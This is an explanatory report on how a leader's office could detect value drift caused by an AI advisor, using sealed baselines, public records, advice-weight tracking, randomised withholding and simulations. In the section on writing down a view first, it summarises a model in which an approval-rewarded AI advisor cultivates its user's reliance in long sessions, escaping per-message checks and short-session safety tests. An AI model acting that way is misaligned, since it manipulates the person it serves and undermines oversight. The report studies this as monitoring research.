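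The direction of the changes can add to the evidence. Her staff could put the same questions to a copy of the advisor with the same version and instructions but no memory or link to her account. They should ask each question several times, since chatbots can answer identical questions differently. Suppose that 33 of the 44 changed answers moved towards the option that the advisor favours. If changes were equally likely in both directions, about 22 would have done so, with a standard deviation of 3.3. The observed 33 is 3.3 standard deviations above that, and chance would produce such a lopsided result only about once in a thousand times.

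That calculation assumes that random changes are equally likely to go towards or away from the advisor's answers, which is true only if Moreau disagreed with the advisor on about half the questions to begin with. When there are only two options, an answer that already matches the advisor's can only move away from it, and one that doesn't match can only move towards it. If she disagreed on 150 of the 200 questions, about three-quarters of random changes would go the advisor's way, so we would expect 33 out of 44 by chance alone. The analysts can correct for this by calculating from her actual starting point, or by checking which way the 24 answers moved in the first fortnight. Even a clear result wouldn't prove that the advisor caused the change, because its answers and hers might both reflect the same expert opinion.

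The test also treats the 200 answers as independent. If the questionnaire contains 40 dilemmas in five wordings each, and her answers to the five wordings move together, the effective sample size is closer to 40 than 200, and z would fall towards 1.2. Because both retests use the same questions, a test that tracks which answers changed on each occasion would be more exact.

The weakest assumption is that Moreau's answers would vary no more over a year than they did over two weeks. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), which concerns how to study people's use of AI over long periods, argues that goals can shift considerably over months because of age, changes in personality and other circumstances. If Moreau would have changed 15% of her answers in a year without any advisor, z falls to 1.8, just below the conventional threshold of 1.96. At 17% it is 1.3. A few percentage points of ordinary change,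 which nobody has measured in a leader, are therefore enough to make the finding statistically insignificant. A president-elect with time could retest herself after three and six months, and only then start using an advisor. Otherwise her office could ask former ministers who don't use one to answer the same questions a year apart, although they won't have been governing during that year.

Changed answers to easy questions need a separate count, because those answers rarely change by chance. Suppose that 50 of the easy questions concern lines the leader will not cross, and that each answer has a 1% chance of changing at random on a retest. Four or more of the 50 would then change by chance in fewer than one in 500 retests. Four changes among the hard questions would not be evidence of drift, since those answers change by chance more often.

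### Why the first record matters

Slow drift can go undetected if Moreau's office compares each test only with the previous one, which will be tempting because that test is recent and she will remember her answers. Suppose that six of her 200 answers change permanently every three months and that 12% vary at each retest without lasting change. Each quarterly test would then differ from the one before on about 14% of the questions, which could not be distinguished from the 12% expected without drift (z is about 0.7). After four quarters, her answers would differ from the first record on about 21% of the questions (z is about 2.5).

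Updating the baseline a little at a time has the same effect. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models people whose AI assistants keep an estimate of their values. At each step, the estimate moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the person's current values. When those values drift at a steady speed, the gap between them and the estimate settles at the drift per step divided by that fraction. With a fraction of one-tenth, the gap is ten steps' worth of drift, whether the person has been drifting for a hundred steps or ten thousand. If Moreau's staff kept updating her baseline like this, it would follow her as she drifted, and the comparison would look as reassuring in her eighth year as in her first.

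New records are still useful as long as they don't replace the first one. They can show when a change began, and her staff can then check what else happened that month, including whether the developer updated the advisor.

Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. If each test has a one in twenty chance of a false alarm, 16 independent quarterly tests over a four-year term would produce at least one more often than not. The tests aren't quite independent, since they all use the same first record, but her office should still set a stricter threshold. If a test raises an alarm, the office should also repeat it a few weeks later, because a change that disappears within weeks isn't value drift.

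### When events justify a new view

Leaders ought to change their minds when the world changes, so an office that treated every changed answer as damage would penalise a president for learning. Fivaz and colleagues compared what parliamentary candidates said before elections with how they voted afterwards. They expected that events would make some positions outdated and that responsible members would then abandon them.

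Events can change ordinary people's preferences quickly. *HorizonBench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems keep up with a user's changing preferences, followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants rated six preferences related to an event they had planned, then rated them again two weeks after it. After 17.5% of the events, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. A president's year has more dramatic events than most people's, though the study doesn't show whether participants' preferences about unrelated things also moved.

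Moreau's note on what would change her mind answers part of this objection. If she said in advance that she would lease the forest once unemployment passed 15%, and it has reached 17%, her new answer matches the baseline. If it has stayed at 6%, she needs to explain the change. Specifying the unemployment rate in a pair of questions also helps, because her answers should then be the same in a boom and in a recession unless she has come to weigh jobs differently.

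The note can't cover an event she never imagined. After an invasion or a pandemic, many of her answers may change for good reasons that she never wrote down. She is also likely to consult the advisor most during a crisis, so the timing of the changes wouldn't show whether the crisis or the advisor had caused them. A baseline could still show which answers had changed, and a sudden change in her view of forest leases would be harder to attribute to an invasion than a change in her view of the defence budget.

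### When words and choices disagree

People's accounts of their values don't always match their choices. Keswani and colleagues asked participants who finished all five sessions how much each detail influenced them, and compared the replies with the weights inferred from their choices. The gap was widest for people whose choices were steadiest, apparently because they relied on few details but reported using more. The differences between groups were only just significant and disappeared when participants ranked the details instead of scoring them. Even so, someone who decides consistently may describe her own values inaccurately.

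For Moreau, this means comparing statements with statements and choices with choices. If she said at the start that forests and revenue mattered equally, but her choices already favoured revenue, the same mismatch a year later isn't drift. Comparing her original statement with her later choices would wrongly suggest that it was. A real change would show up as a difference between her earlier and later choices, or between her earlier and later statements.

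More fundamentally, there may be no stored preference to record. Kanwal and Tran review decades of research suggesting that people often assemble preferences on the spot, depending on the wording and the alternatives. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear the equivalent number who die. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preference was weak at the start. A baseline made of hard choices contains many weak preferences, so the questionnaire may shape the preferences it is supposed to measure.

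Using identical questions every time Moreau is tested removes some of the problem, because the same framing affects her each time. Asking some questions in two forms, one describing what the country gains and the other what it loses, would show which answers depend on the wording. Those answers are poor evidence of drift. The others record how Moreau chooses under fixed conditions, which is not a full record of her values but is enough to show that something has changed.

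Real decisions involve pressures that a questionnaire leaves out. In both kidney studies, members of the public answered questions about fictional patients, and the researchers caution that doctors might answer differently. Moreau won't lose votes over her hypothetical choices. She can partly make up for this by adding to the baseline a few real decisions she made before the advisor arrived, along with the papers she had and her reasons at the time.

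### The cost of holding on to old preferences

If Moreau's office uses the baseline to pull her back towards her old views, it may do harm of its own. Tomašev and colleagues' model describes that harm. Each person in it has values, and so does their surrounding society, in the sense that some values suit its current circumstances better than others. People learn from experience and move towards the values that fit. Meanwhile the AI assistant pulls them back towards its estimate of what they used to want. When circumstances change at a steady speed, people end up lagging behind by

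lag = (1 + pull ÷ updating speed) × speed of change ÷ learning speed

Without the assistant's pull, the first bracket equals one. In the model's default settings, the pull equals the updating speed, so the assistant doubles the lag. A pull five times as strong makes the lag six times as long as it would be without an assistant. After sudden shocks in the simulations, people whose assistants had a weak pull soon recovered, while those whose assistants had a strong pull kept values that no longer suited their circumstances. This second group also kept using their assistants, because the assistants still agreed with them.

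This result concerns assistants that act on old preferences every day. A sealed baseline has no such effect, because nobody reads it between tests. It would become dangerous if a well-meaning official gave it to the advisor as a target, to keep the advisor loyal to the president who won the election. In the model's equations, this is an estimate that never updates. With the default settings, Moreau's values would then move at only a third of the speed at which circumstances changed, and the gap would grow for as long as she held office.

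The researchers propose an assistant whose pull weakens when a person's values fall behind their circumstances and returns to normal once they have caught up. This works in a simulation, where the software can look up which values suit the current circumstances. But an advisor that decided when a president's values were out of date would have the influence over her that a baseline is meant to detect.

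No human data support the model, and its definition of a good fit is debatable. By that definition, a president who kept protecting forests while the rest of her country turned to mining would count as badly adapted. The researchers make no ethical claim for the model and accept that resisting social change is sometimes a moral necessity. Still, their warning applies to how an office responds to a changed answer. If officials treat each change as a fault to repair, Moreau will learn to give her old answers whatever she now thinks, and the baseline will no longer show whether her views have changed. It would be better to show her the changed answers and her original reasons, ask what happened in between, and file her explanation with the first record. The comparison can't settle whether her earlier or later views should prevail.

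## Can a leader's public record serve as the baseline?

Most leaders will never answer 200 paired choices and seal the results, but nearly all have a public record of votes, rulings, speeches and interviews that began long before they had an AI advisor. Researchers have used these records to measure change in American judges and presidents. The four main studies show what the method can detect in powerful people, but none involved AI, so applying it to AI advice is an inference.

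Moreau's questionnaire has the same questions each time, but the questions a leader faces in public life depend on events, opponents and reporters, and they change every year. Each study had to separate a change in the person from a change in what the person was responding to.

### Votes on the US Supreme Court

Epstein, Martin and colleagues (2007), in *Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices*, analysed votes from the Court's 1937 to 2005 terms. Counting liberal votes alone would mislead, because the cases change. A justice who sided with defendants in 60% of cases in one decade and 40% in the next may have become tougher or heard weaker appeals.

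Their method, which two of the co-authors had developed, estimates each justice's position on a line from liberal to conservative, along with each case's cut point, the place on the line where liberal votes give way to conservative ones. If the three leftmost of nine justices vote liberal and the other six vote conservative, the cut point probably lies between the third and fourth justices. One case reveals little else, but many cases with cut points in different places narrow down where each justice stands. The software uses estimated positions to locate the cut points, then uses the cut points to improve the positions, and repeats this many times. Overlapping careers make it possible to place justices from different eras on one scale. Earl Warren and Antonin Scalia never served together, for example, but William Brennan served with both.

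Of the 26 justices who served at least ten terms, 22 drifted. Twelve moved left, seven moved right, and three moved in both directions. Newspaper editorials written when a justice was nominated predicted the first term fairly well, but the typical error was 37% larger by the tenth term. Sandra Day O'Connor stayed close to her starting position for about ten terms and then moved gradually left. If she hadn't, according to Epstein and colleagues, she would probably not have cast the fifth vote that upheld a law school's affirmative action programme in 2003. For nearly ten justices, it took until about the tenth term for their votes to differ significantly from their first, so a president who drifted that slowly could leave office before anyone could measure the change.

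Reputation and self-description were poor guides to these changes. When William Rehnquist died in 2005, the press still called him the architect of a conservative Court, although his estimated position had moved closer to the centrist Anthony Kennedy's than to his own earlier, extreme position. Harry Blackmun dissented when the Court struck down death penalty laws in 1972, but renounced the death penalty in 1994. He told a reporter in 1983 that he was no more liberal than before, yet in 1992 he said he would be disappointed in a justice who didn't grow and develop on the Court.

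The study didn't test why justices moved, and votes alone don't show the reason. It lists causes that others have proposed, including public opinion, pressure from colleagues, and a wish to please the New York Times reporter who covered the Court. An AI advisor would be another possible cause. According to *Ideological Drift Within the United States Supreme Court*, Farnsworth (2007) objected in *The Use and Limits of Martin-Quinn Scores to Assess Supreme Court Justices* that the scores show changes in behaviour but not why those changes matter.

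The method also cannot detect a shift that all the justices share equally. The votes would look the same if the cases had changed instead, and the software attributes the shift to the cases. This could hide an advisor's influence. If every minister in Moreau's Cabinet consulted the same AI system and it made them all equally keener on mining, comparing the ministers with one another would not reveal the change.

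A president also decides alone, so there are no colleagues' rulings on the same decree to compare with. Political scientists have partly solved this problem by placing presidents on the same scale as members of Congress, and Epstein and colleagues use such scores to compare Ronald Reagan with other presidents. This works only for questions on which both the president and legislators have taken a position, which excludes many decisions a president makes in private with an advisor.

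### Judges who took an economics course

*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) comes closest to measuring an advisor's effect on people in power. It studies the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges, an intensive course that trained almost half of US federal judges between 1976 and 1999. The course lasted two to three weeks (In These Times, *This Little-Known Libertarian Training School Is Making Federal Judges More Conservative*), and its students included both Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Clarence Thomas.

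The researchers obtained the attendance records, matched them to published appeals court opinions and a million criminal sentencing decisions, and compared each judge's rulings before and after the course. An early draft, which The Intercept (2018) quotes, also adjusted for year-by-year changes in each judge's regional court. As a simplified example, suppose a judge ruled against government agencies in 50% of cases before attending and 60% afterwards, while colleagues who had not attended went from 50% to 54%. The course would then account for about six points of the ten-point increase.

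This calculation would fail if judges signed up because their views were already changing. The researchers argue that such selection was limited because the course was popular with judges of all backgrounds, often had more applicants than places, and admitted them in order of application. Judges still chose when to apply, so the researchers also tested other characteristics that predicted when judges attended, and found that these could not explain the results.

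After the course, judges used more economics language in their opinions, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and gave harsher criminal sentences. In the early draft, votes against labour and environmental agencies rose sharply and suddenly. Ash and colleagues estimated in a 2017 draft that sentences increased by 20%, or ten months, once judges had gained more discretion over sentencing. That figure is provisional, since the published abstract reports harsher sentences but not the size of the increase. Henry Manne, who founded the course, had claimed that it had no direct effect on how judges decided cases.

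These results weaken the argument that experience protects leaders from influence. A federal judge's job is to weigh opposing arguments impartially, yet a few weeks of teaching changed judges' rulings. The effect also carried over into their work, whereas the opinion shifts that Hackenburg and colleagues measured after single conversations had mostly faded within months. Unlike an AI advisor, a course ends, and its teachers don't adapt every answer to one judge.

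Rulings cannot show whether a judge's values changed or only her beliefs. A judge who rules against an agency may simply have learned that its regulation costs more than she had thought. A judge who gives harsher sentences may have come to believe that long sentences deter crime, or may have come to care more about punishment.

The study also measures an average across many judges, so it can't identify which of them changed because of the course. No such average exists for a single president, but if many mayors started using the same advisor on different, recorded dates, researchers could apply almost the same design to their budgets and planning decisions. They would have to watch for mayors influencing one another. The 2017 draft reports that judges who worked with graduates of the course began to use more economics language. If the same happened among mayors, those without the advisor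 would change too, and the advisor's effect would look smaller than it was.

### Beliefs inferred from speeches

Presidents rarely decide large numbers of similar cases, but they make many speeches. Political scientists use speeches to estimate a leader's operational code, the leader's beliefs about how hostile the political world is and which methods work in it. *Presidential Operational Codes and Foreign Policy Conflicts in the Post-Cold War World* (Walker, Schafer and Young, 1999) estimates the codes of George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton by sorting the actions that each president attributed to himself and to others into different uses of political power.

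The scoring relies on verbs. Promising and rewarding count as cooperative, while threatening and punishing count as hostile. One index is the cooperative share of the actions a leader attributes to others, minus the hostile share. If Moreau's speeches in her first year attribute 40 actions to foreign governments, 30 cooperative and 10 hostile, she scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If the next year's speeches contain 20 of each, she scores zero, which suggests she has come to see the world as less friendly. A parallel index covers the actions she attributes to herself.

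Renshon (2008), in *Stability and Change in Belief Systems*, applied operational code analysis to George W. Bush to test whether a president's beliefs change. He concluded that the results challenge traditional interpretations of the Bush presidency and offer some insight into why beliefs change. Researchers in this field cite a new role, learning on the job and traumatic events as causes. Bush took office and faced the attacks of 11 September 2001 in the same year, so it is hard to attribute a change in that period to one cause. It would also be hard to isolate the effect of an AI advisor that arrived with a new president.

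Operational codes also measure beliefs, not values, so a lower score may mean only that Moreau thinks her neighbours are more dangerous. And her speeches are meant to persuade, so if she wants parliament to approve a larger army, she will describe more threats, whatever she privately believes.

### Answers at press conferences

*Tracking Discourse Complexity Preceding Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (Berisha, Wang and colleagues, 2015) looked for changes in how Ronald Reagan spoke as president. Reagan announced in 1994, more than five years after leaving office, that he had Alzheimer's disease. The researchers took transcripts of his 46 formal press conferences and 101 of George H. W. Bush's, and removed the opening statements and the reporters' questions. They kept the first 1,400 words of answers from each transcript, because speakers repeat words more in longer texts, and counted the distinct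 words, fillers such as "well" and "basically", and vague nouns such as "thing".

Reagan used fewer different words as his presidency went on (correlation with time −0.45) and more fillers and vague nouns (0.36). Bush showed neither trend. Time accounts for about a fifth of the variation in Reagan's vocabulary (0.45² ≈ 0.2). Reagan's doctors and key aides had told a New York Times reporter that they noticed no change in his mental abilities while he was in office. This would therefore be a case where a public record showed something that the people closest to a president had missed.

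Beckmann (2024) disputes the main finding, arguing that reporters increasingly asked follow-up questions. When he held the number and type of questions constant, the rate of different words in Reagan's responses stayed steady for all eight years. His reanalysis concerns vocabulary, so it does not directly address the fillers and vague nouns, but it removes the strongest trend. It also shows that a change in the questions can be mistaken for a change in the person answering them.

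Language Log's *Early Alzheimer's signs in Reagan's speech* raises other problems with the study. One comparison president is too few, relations between presidents and the press vary over time, and professional transcribers usually edit out some hesitations. Even an undisputed decline in vocabulary would reveal nothing about values. The study shows how much can go wrong when analysts look for a gradual change in what a leader says.

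### When an AI drafts the words

Staff write most of a leader's speeches, so speeches were never a pure sample of the leader's own language. AI drafting makes this problem worse, and it can either create false signs of drift or hide real drift. Moreau's score for how she sees the world might fall from 0.5 to 0.1 in the month her office adopts a new drafting tool, although she hasn't changed her mind about anything. If the tool imitates her old speeches, her new ones could still praise forests long after she has stopped caring about them.

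Counts of economics language would have the same problem. A judge's growing use of economic terms is evidence about the judge only if the judge, or a clerk following the judge's lead, chose the terms. If an AI system writes the first draft, the terms may come from the developer's last update to the system.

Drafts can also change the views of the person who delivers them, as Jakesch and colleagues found with ordinary writers. If Moreau's speeches began to favour mining in March and her unrehearsed answers began to do so in September, the order would suggest that the drafts had influenced her. It wouldn't be proof, because she could have already chosen the policy and introduced it in her speeches first.

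Votes, vetoes and pardons make a better baseline than speeches because the leader has to make a choice, even if someone else writes the explanation. An advisor can still influence these decisions, since a leader may sign papers unread or choose only among the options her advisor offers. Moreau's office could still build a useful record from decisions that recur, such as applications to lease public land. It would need to record the price offered, the condition of the land and the number of jobs at stake for each one, so that nobody mistakes her response to better offers for a change in her priorities.

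Her unscripted remarks are the best remaining evidence from her words. The White House Transition Project's *Six Presidents and Their Interchanges with Reporters* (2018) sorts the press exchanges of presidents from Reagan to Trump into press conferences, short question sessions and interviews. *An Empirical Analysis of Popular Press Claims Regarding Linguistic Change* uses Donald Trump's television interviews, on the reasoning that answering questions puts demands on speakers that can expose a decline. Recordings are better than transcripts, which editors may have tidied. Private writing can help too, but *The Reagan Diaries Reconsidered* (2015) cautions that the published text of Reagan's diaries, which a historian abridged and edited, can't support a definitive analysis.

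The advisor can also influence unscripted speech. Moreau may rehearse with it before an interview, or repeat a phrase from that morning's briefing. If the phrase keeps appearing in her answers, the advisor has probably affected her vocabulary, but analysts would need to look at her decisions to see whether it has affected her priorities.

The amount of material also depends on the leader. Reagan held 46 press conferences, fewer than six a year, which yielded about 8,000 analysed words a year on whatever subjects reporters raised. Moreau could give analysts better material by letting one interviewer ask her the same ten questions every year, on camera and without notes. Her answers would be easier to compare than those from ordinary interviews, though probably less candid than those in a sealed questionnaire.

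## What would the leader have decided without the advisor?

Nobody can watch President Moreau decide the same case on the same day both with and without her advisor, so what she would have decided alone is always an estimate. Researchers usually deal with this problem by comparing groups, as the study of American judges did with those who had and hadn't taken an economics course. A country has only one president, so her office needs substitutes for a comparison group, and each of them leaves something out.

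Suppose the advisor breaks down after a year of advising the leader, and she rules on a mining lease alone. Her office then knows what she decides without advice that day, but not what she would have wanted or decided if the advisor had never existed, because the earlier advice may have shaped her priorities.

No head of government is known to have tried any of these substitutes for this purpose. The evidence comes from hospital doctors, American survey participants, simulated users and mathematical models. The figures for Moreau are invented.

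### Writing down a view first

The cheapest substitute is for Moreau to write down her own answer before she reads the advisor's, and then record her final decision. Researchers who study how people take advice summarise the result as the weight of advice, the share of the distance between the first answer and the advice that the final answer covers:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

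A weight of zero means that she ignored the advice, and a weight of one means that she adopted it in full.

In January, a district asks how much of its state forest it may open to mining. Moreau writes down 40%, the advisor recommends 60%, and she settles on 50%. The weight she gives the advice is (50 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.5. In December, another district with the same unemployment, kind of forest and offer from the mining company asks the same question. Moreau writes down 56%, the advisor again recommends 60%, and she settles on 58%. The weight is again (58 − 56) ÷ (60 − 56) = 0.5.

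An official who tracks the weight she gives the advice would report no change, and one who tracks how far each piece of advice visibly moved her would report that its influence had fallen from 10 points to 2. But her first answer has moved 16 points towards the advisor's position. If she would still have chosen 40% without the advisor, its total effect was 10 points in January and 18 in December, and monitoring single decisions would detect only 2 of those 18 points. If her first answer ever reaches 60%, it will match the advice, so the visible shift will be zero and the weight will be impossible to calculate.

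She could drift this far without any sudden change. Her first answer would go from 40% to 56% in 11 months if it moved just 14% or so of the remaining distance toward the advice each month. The largest monthly change would be less than three percentage points, which would be hard to tell from ordinary variation.

The weight also becomes less reliable as her first answer approaches the advice. If her final figure shifts by one point at random, the January weight changes by 0.05 and the December weight by 0.25. The weight can't be used for a yes-or-no decision, such as a pardon, unless she rates how strongly she favours each option.

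A weight of 0.5 alone is no cause for alarm. If the advisor knows more about mining than she does, meeting it halfway may be sensible, and the weight doesn't show whether she has learned some geology or now cares less about forests. Her office can learn more by comparing her first answers with one another. The rise from 40% in January to 56% in December is a change that the weight doesn't show, provided that the two cases are alike and nothing else happened that year to justify a new view. The sealed baseline has the same problem, because events can also justify departing from it.

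In this example, Moreau gives the advice the same weight all year, but the weight can grow too. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person who consults an AI system that can only talk. In each round, the person either does what the advice directs or does what they would have done anyway. The probability that they follow the advice is the influence coefficient, and it changes as they go:

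next coefficient = (1 − decay) × coefficient + cultivation × (1 − coefficient)

Cultivation is how much the latest message builds reliance, and decay is how fast reliance fades with disuse. Oberman's example is a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking and a year later can't work out the route alone, even though the driver's goals never changed.

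A message can build reliance while recommending what the person was about to do anyway, so a check on how far each message moves a decision will miss some of the messages that matter, however strict it is. Oberman considers an advisor whose reward is the person's approval in each round, and shows that building reliance increases the advisor's total reward only if the relationship is long enough. In his worked example, the advisor's best strategy is to build reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but not in sessions of 15. The switching point depends on the numbers he chose, but the result is still a reason for Moreau's office to distrust any safety test that used short sessions, since her advisor may remember a year of conversations.

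Oberman's model doesn't cover changes in what the person wants, which he leaves to future work. It covers the case where Moreau follows more of the advice, while the forest example covers the case where she needs less advice to reach the same conclusion. A real advisor could cause both changes.

### Withholding advice at random

Moreau's office could toss a coin whenever an application to lease public land arrives. If it lands heads, the advisor helps prepare the case. Otherwise, Moreau decides with her civil servants alone. Without the coin, she might save the hardest cases for the advisor, and the advised and unadvised decisions would then differ for reasons unrelated to the advice.

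Suppose she rules on 80 applications in a year. She approves 26 of the 40 advised ones (65%) and 18 of the 40 unadvised ones (45%). The gap is 20 points, but z is only 1.8, just below the conventional threshold. If the same rates held over 160 applications, z would be about 2.5. Few presidents rule personally on 160 similar cases in a year, so this method suits a planning minister better than a head of state. If the advisor is good, the method also puts half of the applicants at a disadvantage, because she decides their cases without its help.

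Even a clear result would show only how the advice affected the cases it was about. If Tuesday's advice changes how the leader thinks about leases, it also affects her unadvised decision on Wednesday. Researchers who test drugs by switching patients between treatments call this carry-over. In the forest example, a coin-toss experiment would show 50% with advice and 40% without it in January, but 58% and 56% in December. The office would wrongly conclude that the advisor had lost four-fifths of its influence, because the leader's unadvised decisions in December would still reflect earlier advice.

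Carry-over may already have appeared among doctors who perform colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel. One measure of these doctors' skill is how often they find an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that in late 2021 four Polish centres began routinely using an AI system that points out adenomas, and then randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), writing in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, looked only at the unassisted examinations by 19 experienced doctors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI system arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6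 to 10.5 percentage points.

The fall in detection appears only when the researchers compare unassisted examinations from before and after the AI system arrived. Random assignment doesn't protect that comparison, because it makes assisted and unassisted examinations comparable only after the system arrived, and other things changed at that time too. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out to Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. Budzyń and colleagues concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" unassisted detection, in a passage that HMP Global Learning Network quotes.

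The study concerns skill rather than values, since the doctors presumably wanted to find growths as much as before, and there is a correct answer to whether a growth is there. It is still a useful warning about comparisons for Moreau's office. If the researchers had compared only assisted with unassisted examinations after the AI system arrived, any decline in the doctors' unaided skill would have made the AI look more helpful than it was. Moreau's drift would have the opposite effect on her coin-toss record, because her unadvised decisions move towards the advised ones and make the advisor look less influential. In both cases, the unassisted decisions no longer show what the person was like before the AI arrived. Oberman admits a similar weakness in his own model, which always compares the advised person with someone whose unaided ability never declines.

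### Periods without the advisor

A longer break could give the effects of earlier advice time to fade. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics. The doctors did 5,013 examinations in total, some before they had an AI system, some with it, and some after the researchers had removed it. The researchers counted how often a doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

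Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI system and was 36.3% after its removal. When the researchers adjusted for which doctor had carried out each examination, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same before the AI system was introduced and after it was removed. This adjustment matters because the three doctors with the lowest rates at the start carried out 299 of the 678 examinations in the first phase and only 56 of the 476 in the last. The comparison did not adjust for changes in the patients, who were older in the last phase and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease. The six experienced doctors' rate barely changed, from 28.3% to 26.7% and then 27.2%.

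These results are compatible with the Polish ones. Budzyń and colleagues measured unassisted work while the doctors were still using the AI system for other patients, and Pedersen and colleagues measured it after the system had gone. The Norwegian researchers suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. But some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase (one did only 14), so the study could have missed a modest lasting effect.

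The results for individual doctors matter most for a leader, because her office has only one person to study. Between the first and last phases, three of the less experienced doctors got worse, two improved and two stayed about the same. Half of the experienced doctors got better and half got worse. One experienced doctor found polyps in 36.1% of 216 examinations before the AI system and 28.5% of 260 after it. A gap that wide would arise by chance about one time in thirteen, so it is unsurprising to see one among 13 doctors. Moreau's office could therefore have hundreds of comparable decisions from before and after her use of the advisor and still be unable to tell whether she had changed.

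How long a break needs to last depends on how quickly the influence fades. Oberman's equation can give a rough idea using invented rates. Suppose each daily consultation closes 5% of the remaining gap to full reliance, and 2% of existing reliance fades each day. The influence coefficient would settle at 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.02), or about 71%. If the consultations then stopped, half of the reliance would remain after 34 days, and a two-week holiday would remove only a quarter of it.

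Values may respond differently to a break from the advisor than skill and reliance do. A doctor who goes back to unassisted work practises the lost skill with every patient, but Moreau gets no similar practice at preferring forests. If her officials have rewritten their plans around mining revenue, everything she reads during the break may confirm her new ranking. In the Hong Kong experiment on moral judgements, participants' changed ratings of wrongdoing had not faded two weeks after they talked with the chatbot.

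A break can at least separate a passing influence from a lasting one. If Moreau's first answers return to around 40% after three months, the advisor was influencing her decisions but had not permanently changed her values. If they stay at 56%, the change has lasted, but the break can't show what caused it. An office that compared her decisions before and during the break might even see little difference and conclude that the advisor had no effect, although its full effect had come before the break.

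Moreau also can't promise to go without the advisor in a crisis, and if her ministers keep using it, its framing will still reach her in their papers. Her office could use the break to clear the advisor's stored memory of her. Oberman shows that resetting the memory often enough removes the advisor's incentive to build reliance, although it doesn't undo the effects of earlier advice.

### Officials who have no advisor

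Officials who don't use an AI advisor can show how much a person in a similar position would have changed over the same year. Suppose eight such provincial governors answer the same forest question as Moreau at the start and end of a year in which a recession begins. Their average answer rises from 42% to 52%, while Moreau's rises by 16 points. Subtracting the governors' 10 points leaves 6 points that the recession doesn't explain.

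Those 6 points might still be due to chance, since governors change by different amounts. If the eight governors' changes ranged from 2 to 15 points, Moreau changed more than any of them. But if she were a ninth governor whom the advisor had not affected, she would still have a one-in-nine chance of having changed the most. The office would need at least 19 governors for comparison to reduce that chance to one in twenty, and a country may not have that many.

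Finding similar officials is harder still. No governor commands an army, and a governor who avoids AI in 2026 may be older, more cautious or more sceptical of new industries than one who doesn't. If the governors belong to Moreau's party and copy her new enthusiasm for mining, subtracting their change will remove some of the drift that the office wants to find. A governor who doesn't use an AI advisor may still have staff who do.

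Former ministers, opposition leaders and heads of government in neighbouring countries are less likely to follow Moreau's lead, but they also resemble her less. The office could compare her with several of these groups and see whether the results agree. If she moved much further than all of them, the shared recession would be a poor explanation.

### A simulated leader

If no similar person exists, a language model might imitate one. The office could give it Moreau's interviews, votes and questionnaire answers from before she had an advisor, and ask how she would have decided a case that came up a year later. A simulation can answer questions that nobody thought to include in a sealed questionnaire.

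In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested how well such simulations match real people. An AI voice interviewer asked 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for around two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys and repeated the outcome measures two weeks later. The researchers then told a language model to imitate each person and compared its answers with the person's own on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes.

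| How the researchers produced the answer | Share matching the person's own |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 35% |
| Always giving the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from age, gender, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and the surveys | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Other papers often cite this project for an accuracy of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure is normalised, meaning the simulation was 85% as accurate as people are at reproducing their own answers after two weeks. By the same calculation, the best simulation in the table scores about 92% (72.8 ÷ 79.5), although its answers differed from the real person's more than a quarter of the time.

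*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) is less encouraging. It reports a large set of tests of "digital twins", which are AI models of real individuals. The twins' answers correlated only weakly with their humans' answers (0.20 on average) and were only modestly more accurate than those of the same language model without the personal information. Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.64 on survey questions with ordered answers. The difference may come from the material each project gave its simulations or from the questions it asked them. An office therefore can't assume that a simulation of its leader will be accurate.

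Even a simulation as good as the best in the table would detect drift poorly. Suppose it matched Moreau on 72.8% of 200 paired choices. Its answers would differ from hers about 54 times before she had changed. If she then permanently reversed a tenth of her answers, the number of differences would rise only to about 64, because some of her new answers would match ones the simulation had previously got wrong. Chance would produce a rise that large about one time in six. A recorded baseline of her answers would detect the same drift better. If 12% of her answers varied from one sitting to the next, the drift would raise the number of changed answers from 24 to about 39, a rise that chance would produce only about one time in fifty.

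The kind of error matters as well as the amount. Park and colleagues found that interviews and surveys did not improve the simulations' predictions of what people did in economic games played for real money. The simulations stayed closer to the choice that earns the most than real participants did. Simulated attitudes also followed political ideology more closely than real people's do, although the interviews and surveys reduced this distortion by more than half.

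Both errors would be serious in Moreau's case. A simulation that favours the profitable option might have leased the forest from the start. If the real Moreau then drifted towards mining, her decisions would move closer to the simulation's, and the office would conclude that she had never changed. Her love of forests may also be unusual in her party, so a simulation that relies on party stereotypes could leave it out and lead the office to see drift where there is none.

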